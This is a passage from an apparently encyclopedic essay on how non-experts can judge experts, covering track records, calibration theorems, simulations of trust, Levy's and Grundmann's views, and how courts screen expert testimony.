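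Two people can share a bias without being equally accurate. A specialist who is right 85% of the time and claims 95% is as overconfident as an amateur who is right 60% of the time and claims 70%, but is a much better adviser. The bigger weakness in Mizrahi's argument is that it generalizes from what is "often" true of experts to expert judgment as a whole. Shanteau's lists suggest that some fields would fail Mizrahi's test and others would pass it easily, so the argument justifies caution about stock tips but gives little reason to doubt an astronomer.

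### Successes that prove less than they seem to

Even in a field with real experts, a good track record may measure the wrong thing. New brake pads can work perfectly even if the old ones weren't worn out, so a mechanic's record of successful repairs doesn't show whether the repairs were needed, as with the needless dental treatment in Zurich.

Levy considers a customer who checks a mechanic by asking friends how often theirs recommend new brake pads. Friends drive differently and on different roads, so a fair comparison would require assigning many drivers to mechanics at random, which no customer can do. It is easier to keep the old part and show it to a second mechanic, but this only works for parts that come out in one piece.

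In public disputes, people may not agree on what counts as success. Levy returns to the Covid-19 lockdowns, whose costs and benefits are hard to measure even in hindsight. Researchers disagree about how many deaths an economic slowdown causes. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other research finds that total death rates tend to fall in recessions. If researchers can't agree on how a past policy turned out, an outsider can't use it to judge the people who recommended it.

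Levy concludes that track records are of little use as a criterion, since any dispute that a clear record could settle would be over by now. This explains well why the famous disputes last. It is less convincing for ordinary choices, because new roofers and financial advisers keep appearing, and somebody has to check them for the first time. People also don't always use the records that exist. For example, political experts had been making predictions for decades before Tetlock began scoring them.

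A claimant can also cause the outcome he predicts. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions came true because he infected the patients by not washing his hands in between. Similarly, a bank chairman who predicts that a rival will fail may help cause the failure. It is safest to score predictions about outcomes that the forecaster can't influence.

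### Following the early winners

If everyone can see the records, people will start to follow whoever is ahead. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to study how this affects a scientific community where every scientist has perfect information about everyone else's past success.

The scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In each round, each scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more carelessly than others. Each prediction about a toss gets a Brier score, and a scientist's track record is the average of their scores. In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also move their beliefs toward those of the scientists with the best records.

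Listening to the best performers made the simulated community less accurate on average over 600 runs, and made prestige a much poorer guide to who was right. Some scientists had good records in the early rounds by luck. Others adopted their mistaken beliefs, and soon everybody believed roughly the same thing, so you couldn't tell them apart by their records. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 72% will have an average Brier score only 0.0004 worse than someone who says 70%, and it would take thousands of tosses to notice the difference.

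Waiting solved most of the problem. When the scientists ignored each other's records for the first 50 tosses, their accuracy improved greatly once they began to listen. Having half of them choose at random whom to consult helped less, because they sometimes listened to people who were wrong. Huang points out that waiting is often impractical, because experiments are expensive and there may be few past predictions to judge by.

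The result depends on how the followers learn. In a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, communities end up consulting their most reliable members. Each scientist in that model learns slowly and only from the people they have personally consulted, so no one becomes famous through early luck. Huang thinks real science lies somewhere between the two models.

A layperson who privately follows the person with the best record does no harm to that record. The simulation matters more for someone who trusts a scientist because other scientists do, since their trust may have begun with a lucky first result. It also supports the arithmetic, by which a record of seven out of ten is a poor reason to follow anybody, especially if many others already do.

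### Passing a test without knowing anything

An impostor who knows how a test works can sometimes pass it even when the record is long, the outcomes are clear and nobody has influenced them. In 1998 the statisticians Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

An impostor can make his rain forecasts match how often it rains, without knowing anything about the weather, by keeping a tally for each probability he uses. Suppose it has rained on more than 50% of the days when he said 50%, and on fewer than 60% of the days when he said 60%. The first number has been too low and the second too high, so he picks one of them at random for tomorrow. Rain will improve the tally for 60% and worsen the one for 50%, and a dry day will do the opposite. By carefully choosing the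 odds of picking each number, he can keep the expected error small either way, and over thousands of days the errors average out.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the same problem affects every test that ends after a fixed number of days and that someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass, whatever those probabilities were. An ignorant forecaster can almost certainly pass any such test too, by choosing forecasts at random in a particular way.

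The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature was choosing the weather, he could pass by announcing the true probabilities. By a basic theorem of game theory, a player in a game like this who may randomize can guarantee as much by moving first as he could by moving second, knowing the opponent's strategy. A forecaster without that knowledge can therefore find a random mixture of forecasts that passes against any weather.

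Two things make these theorems less alarming. Finding the right mixture may take an enormous amount of calculation, and no one suggests that ordinary quacks do it. The theorems also assume that the tester starts out knowing nothing, so the test has to pass the truth, whatever it is. A tester with some independent knowledge, like the curator with her rough guess about the map, can refuse to pass claims that don't fit it.

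The easiest way to keep an impostor from passing is to test two people on the same events. Suppose it rains every second day. An impostor who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A rival who has noticed the pattern says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. It rains every time the rival says 100%, so a scorer who knows nothing about weather can see that the impostor's 50% is wrong for those days. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart developed a test of this kind in 2008. In the same year, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of the probabilities each gave to what actually happened will favor the informed one, unless the other's forecasts were also close to the truth.

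Comparing two rivals can identify an expert only if at least one of them knows something. If both are impostors, one will still come out ahead, and that lead may look like skill. It therefore helps to compare both with a simple rule, such as forecasting a 20% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 20% of days. A forecaster who can't beat that rule over a long run has shown no sign of knowing more than how often it rains.

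## Whether an outsider's choice of expert can be justified

A layperson can learn something from credentials, agreement, interests and track records, but the supporters of a quack often cite the same kinds of evidence. Levy argued in 2024 that this is normal in public disputes. He agrees with Goldman that these are the right things to look at, and thinks people often gain knowledge by using them. Goldman hoped they could show that one layperson is trusting well and another badly, but Levy denies this.

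### The same criteria on both sides

According to Levy, people who reject climate science usually check their experts about as carefully as people who accept it. Most viewers of Fox News don't look up a guest's credentials, and neither do most readers of the New York Times. Both groups notice the institution named in the caption or introduction and reasonably assume that an outlet they trust has picked someone sound. Anyone who looks further will find good credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, was president of the US National Academy of Sciences before he became an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science.

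Laypeople lack the knowledge to get past these surface signs. Contrarians say that climate scientists have interests too, because they need grants and want prestige. Levy partly agrees, since many scientists' salaries depend partly on grants. The usual reply is that anyone who overturned the consensus would become famous, but overturning it would take several laboratories years of work, which a dissenter might struggle to fund. Levy doesn't think climate scientists are as compromised as the people paid to attack them, but he doubts that a layperson could establish this. The tobacco industry, for instance, paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, and it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting and a government grant isn't.

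Levy therefore compares laypeople who try to settle such disputes with epistemic trespassers, experts who judge matters outside their own field. If a physicist is unreliable about vaccines, a layperson deciding which vaccine scientist is right can hardly be more reliable. Knowing that a belief was formed this way is a reason to doubt it.

Deciding whether glaciologists defer to one another too much takes knowledge of glaciology, but finding out that a witness has never worked on glaciers doesn't. Simple checks like the second can still mislead. The philosopher Johnny Brennan treats the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are changing the climate, as a trespasser in a field outside his expertise. Levy points out that climate science employs many physicists, so Happer's training doesn't settle whether he is one.

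Levy says that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a doctor with a university degree, and someone who distrusts tobacco companies will distrust the researchers they pay. This can stop a person who trusts the right institutions from being fooled by a mail-order diploma, but it can't help anyone whose trust was misplaced to begin with.

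### What can break the symmetry

Two people can disagree about who is an expert without either of them reasoning badly. In an invented case, Adams and Baker both claim to be experts, and exactly one of them is. A university endorses Adams and a private institute endorses Baker. A sound institution endorses the real expert 90% of the time, while an unsound one picks at random. Carla thinks there is a 90% chance that the university is sound and a 10% chance that the institute is, and Dan thinks the reverse. Carla should then be 84% sure of Adams, and Dan should be 84% sure of Baker. Looking at the endorsements more carefully wouldn't change either conclusion.

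Now suppose the university and the institute each make ten predictions that anyone can check. A sound institution gets 90% right and an unsound one gets half. The university gets nine right and the institute gets five.

| What Carla and Dan have seen | Carla's confidence in Adams | Dan's confidence in Adams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The endorsements | 84% | 16% |
| The university's predictions as well | 88% | 44% |
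| The institute's predictions as well | 90% | 81% |

People with opposite loyalties can therefore come to agree if they can all see some results. This supports Goldman's suggestion that trust can spread outward from a few proven experts. Extending trust is much less arbitrary when it starts with someone whose work has passed a test.

Levy would answer that the two sides in a lasting dispute don't accept the same results. Climate contrarians, for example, say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record. If Dan thinks the university faked its nine successes, they won't affect his judgment. Or he might accept that they are real but doubt that they have much to do with the question Adams and Baker are arguing about.

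Levy's argument is much weaker when nobody contests the results. Someone with pneumonia who goes to a doctor rather than a plumber is justified in that choice without weighing any medical arguments. As Levy could point out, the patient's trust in the doctor rests partly on trust in medical schools and licensing boards, but the patient also has some evidence that doesn't come from doctors, such as having seen broken bones set and infections clear up. Plumbers also don't claim to treat pneumonia, so there is no dispute to settle.

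A doctor and a homeopath may both have plenty of satisfied patients if most of those patients had colds. Choosing between two cardiologists who disagree about an operation is harder still, because the patient has almost no visible results to go on. Pérez-González emphasizes that novices differ from one another, so the difficulty also depends on who is choosing. A retired nurse is a layperson about heart surgery but will probably judge a surgeon's record better than most patients would.

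### More hopeful views

Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He ended by asking what kinds of education and intermediaries could help novices rely less on blind trust. Anderson is more confident. She thinks citizens can already make reliable judgments about which experts to believe, and that the main problem is that many don't try. She recommends conversation across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information.

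Levy and Anderson therefore disagree about what would happen if everyone took her advice. Anderson thinks the two sides should move closer together, while Levy thinks each would return with more reasons for what it already believed. The abortion experiment by Güngör and colleagues partly supports both. People gave credit for relevant training, as Levy would expect, but they gave more weight to whether the author shared their opinion. Levy says people mostly use the criteria as well as anyone could expect, but this result suggests they could do better without learning any medicine.

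Brennan suggests that novices examine how they judge experts. That might help someone who doesn't realize how much politics affects their trust in experts. He called his optimism "reserved" from the start, and after Jamie Carlin Watson and Martin Hinton criticized the proposal, he conceded in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, that they were right to temper it further. Even someone who notices a bias still has to find a better source.

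Grundmann's rule is that laypeople should follow the majority of working scientists. He thinks agreement among experts is the best guide, but laypeople can't start there because they would first have to know who the experts are. He therefore proposes that they trust science to select its members. Science at its best admits trained or talented people, lets them compete openly, and rewards rigor, so laypeople can treat working scientists as experts in a minimal sense. Grundmann says this trust should end if laypeople learn that a science has broken its own rules, as happened with race theory in Nazi Germany.

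He tests the rule on a German argument about diesel cars. European law limits nitrogen oxides in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic meter, and German cities were considering driving bans to meet that limit. In 2018 the German society of lung specialists published a paper saying that even levels below the limit harmed old and sick people. Dieter Köhler, a lung doctor, replied in a statement with 113 other signatories. He argued that smokers inhale far more of these gases and would die within months if the official view were right.

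In January 2019 Köhler debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Both were professors. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann was awkward and kept citing studies, and viewers didn't know what to think. Grundmann says a quick look at Wikipedia would have helped them. Wichmann did research on the effects of nitrogen oxides, and most specialists agreed with him. Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied those effects.

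The rule works well here because Köhler's supporters mostly accepted science as an institution. It would help less with someone who believed that environmental researchers had shut out their critics. Grundmann says that laypeople might learn of such failures from journalists, but then they have to know which journalists to trust. His rule is a good starting point, but laypeople still have to trust some source to begin with.

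Grundmann also holds that laypeople who have recognized an expert should set aside their own opinions on the subject. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) examines the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on that authority. If a man with a medical diploma tells you that the heart is in the foot, you should doubt the diploma, even though this relies on your own opinion about anatomy. It is probably sensible to give an expert's word a lot of weight while allowing that some statements are too absurd to accept.

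All of these views assume that a field is connected to something outsiders can observe. Neither Carla nor Dan, for example, could have learned from predictions in a field that makes none. Nguyen's cognitive islands are fields without such a connection, though he doesn't conclude that expert advice there is useless.

### How trust spreads

On Levy's account, much depends on whom a person trusts first. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated how such trust could arise in a group where nobody has a reputation yet. They used real answers from 376 Americans, who had judged how probable 1,200 general-knowledge claims were, half of them true.

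Each simulated person copied one participant's answers and had an urn containing one ticket for every member of the group. In each round, they picked a claim at random, drew a ticket and compared answers with the person named on it, and the simulation then revealed the truth. If the other person's answer was closer, they added another ticket with that person's name to the urn. Otherwise they added one with their own name. Nobody kept records or thought about who was reliable. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, how often others consulted a person correlated at about 0.8 with how often that person was right. The group identified its best members faster when everyone drew from one shared urn, which works like a public reputation.

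Sharing reputations did harm in Huang's simulation of scientists tossing coins. One likely reason is that the scientists moved their beliefs toward the leaders', which made everyone's record look alike. Douven and Kriegeskorte's people never change their answers, so following someone can't spoil the evidence about who is good.

The simulation makes the task easier for laypeople than it is in real life, because the truth comes out in every round and nobody lies. The researchers report that consulting others made people more accurate, but they score each person on the better of the two answers after the truth is known, while a real patient has to choose between two doctors before it is known. The result about who becomes popular is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this scoring.

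When the truth doesn't come out, people have to rely on endorsements. One proposal, meant partly for deciding which researchers to fund, adapts PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. The personalized version starts from sources you already trust. For example, a walk might begin with your doctor. At each person, the walk has a 20% chance of stopping, and otherwise it moves to someone whom that person endorses, chosen at random. Each person's score is the chance that the walk stops with them. A quack with a thousand fake accounts praising him would come top in a simple count of endorsements, but he scores zero here unless someone the walk can reach from your doctor endorses him.

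The main objection is that people would game it. Suppose your doctor endorses four specialists, and one of them endorses five people, including a quack who paid for the endorsement. The walk reaches each of the five 3.2% of the time. An honest person among them, who endorses others, scores about 0.6% if the walk never comes back. The quack endorses only a fake account, which endorses only him, so no endorsement leads the walk out of the pair. He scores about 1.8%, nearly three times the honest person's score.

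Researchers already trade citations to improve their standing, and handing out money by these scores would give them more reason to. The personalized version limits the damage, because a cheat has to get near the particular people you trust. But if you start by trusting a quack, it will find you more quacks. The problem is worse in what Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls an echo chamber, whose members have actively discredited outside voices. In what he calls an epistemic bubble, those voices are merely missing, and hearing one may be enough to help.

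### Changing what people hear

Levy proposes improving the information that reaches laypeople instead of advising them on how to choose. He wants reliable news sources to have a wider reach, genuine experts to be easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims. He compares this to commerce, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller once people began to move freely between cities, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to vouch for goods and credit. He admits that anyone with the power to shape what laypeople hear would be tempted to abuse it.

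Anyone who reshapes the media or the school syllabus has to judge which sources are reliable across many fields, so at least some non-experts must be able to tell good experts from bad. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, raise this as an objection to Levy's earlier book, *Bad Beliefs*, though they favor the general approach.

They think outsiders can often justify their choice of expert, and give the example of a follower of a doomsday cult. When the world doesn't end on the date the leader predicted, the leader produces a complicated calculation that moves the date by a year. The follower can't check the calculation, and the leader is as clever and respected as before. But the follower can still see that someone who rearranges a theory at the last minute is probably not an expert.

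Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that he never recommended uncritical trust, because people normally weigh a speaker's competence and motives without any training. But he rejects a general rule of distrusting anyone who seems to be making excuses. Climate contrarians, for example, think scientists made excuses for some cold winters by switching from "global warming" to "climate change". He says laypeople should be very slow to conclude that an expert is wrong, and should never do so without help from others who know the field.

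This is good advice for most people, but it is hard for the cult member to follow, since the experts nearby all belong to the cult. A layperson can also often see another difference between the two cases. The day the cult leader named passed without the predicted event, whereas a cold winter doesn't contradict a forecast about average temperatures over decades. A failed prediction is fairly strong evidence against a supposed expert if it was specific and everyone can see that it failed.

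Levy accepts that official status can mislead too. He says people whose views are far from the scientific consensus have taken over the US Department of Health and Human Services. The example is awkward for his own proposal, because a health department is one of the first institutions anyone would ask to direct the public to reliable sources.

### Judges as outsiders

American courts have been running something like a test of this question for a century, because judges have to decide which experts a jury may hear. They have plenty of time, hear arguments from both sides and work from a written list of criteria, but most of them aren't scientists.

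The older rule comes from a 1923 murder case, *Frye v. United States*. James Frye's lawyers wanted to use an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure, but the court refused because the technique hadn't gained general acceptance in its field. A judge who follows *Frye* asks whether the relevant scientists accept a technique instead of assessing the science directly, much as Grundmann advises. The rule's weakness is that the answer can depend on which field the judge chooses, since lie-detector examiners are likely to accept lie detectors and psychologists may not.

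In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now had to assess the expert's method themselves. They could ask whether the theory had been or could be tested, whether it had been peer reviewed, how often the method gave wrong results, and whether scientists generally accepted it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by making a theory's scientific status depend on whether it could be proved false. When the case went back to a lower court, the judges called themselves "certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

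Under the current federal rule, Rule 702, the side that offers an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on enough facts, the methods are reliable, and the opinion applies them reliably to the case. This burden has been in the rule's text since December 2023. Some state courts still use *Frye*.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Most agreed that judges should screen experts, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% error rates. They tended to give the most weight to general acceptance. The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who struggles to define a term in an interview may do better with briefs from both sides, but even a large improvement on these figures could leave most judges without a clear understanding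 of the criteria.

In a more direct test, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a hostile workplace case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as no control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review made a reliable difference to the judges' decisions.

McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Núñez (2009) ran a similar experiment with 248 people eligible for jury service. These mock jurors gave lower marks to a study with no control group but missed two other flaws: groups that differed in more than one way, and an experimenter who knew which result the researchers wanted. A year later, McAuliff and a colleague found the same pattern in a child abuse case.

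In theory, the expert on the other side should point out such flaws. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with a written trial in which the defense expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some mock jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version criticized the research methods. The opposing testimony made jurors more skeptical of the defense expert whether the research was sound or flawed. This casts doubt on Goldman's idea that novices can learn from watching experts answer each other. However, the mock jurors read a transcript alone, while a real jury would have watched the witnesses and discussed the case.

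These studies fit Levy's claim that applying criteria well takes knowledge of the subject, although spotting a missing control group takes much less of it than a career scientist has. They also suggest that judges are better at answering questions about who accepts a method than about whether it works.

Judges can appoint their own experts. In 1996 Sam Pointer, a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields to review the evidence that implants caused disease. Two years later they reported finding no convincing link. Pointer didn't have to choose between the witnesses each side had hired, but he had to find neutral scientists, and he relied on a selection panel to suggest them. A patient can do something similar by asking a trusted family doctor which surgeon they would choose for a relative, though the answer will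 be only about as reliable as the family doctor's judgment.
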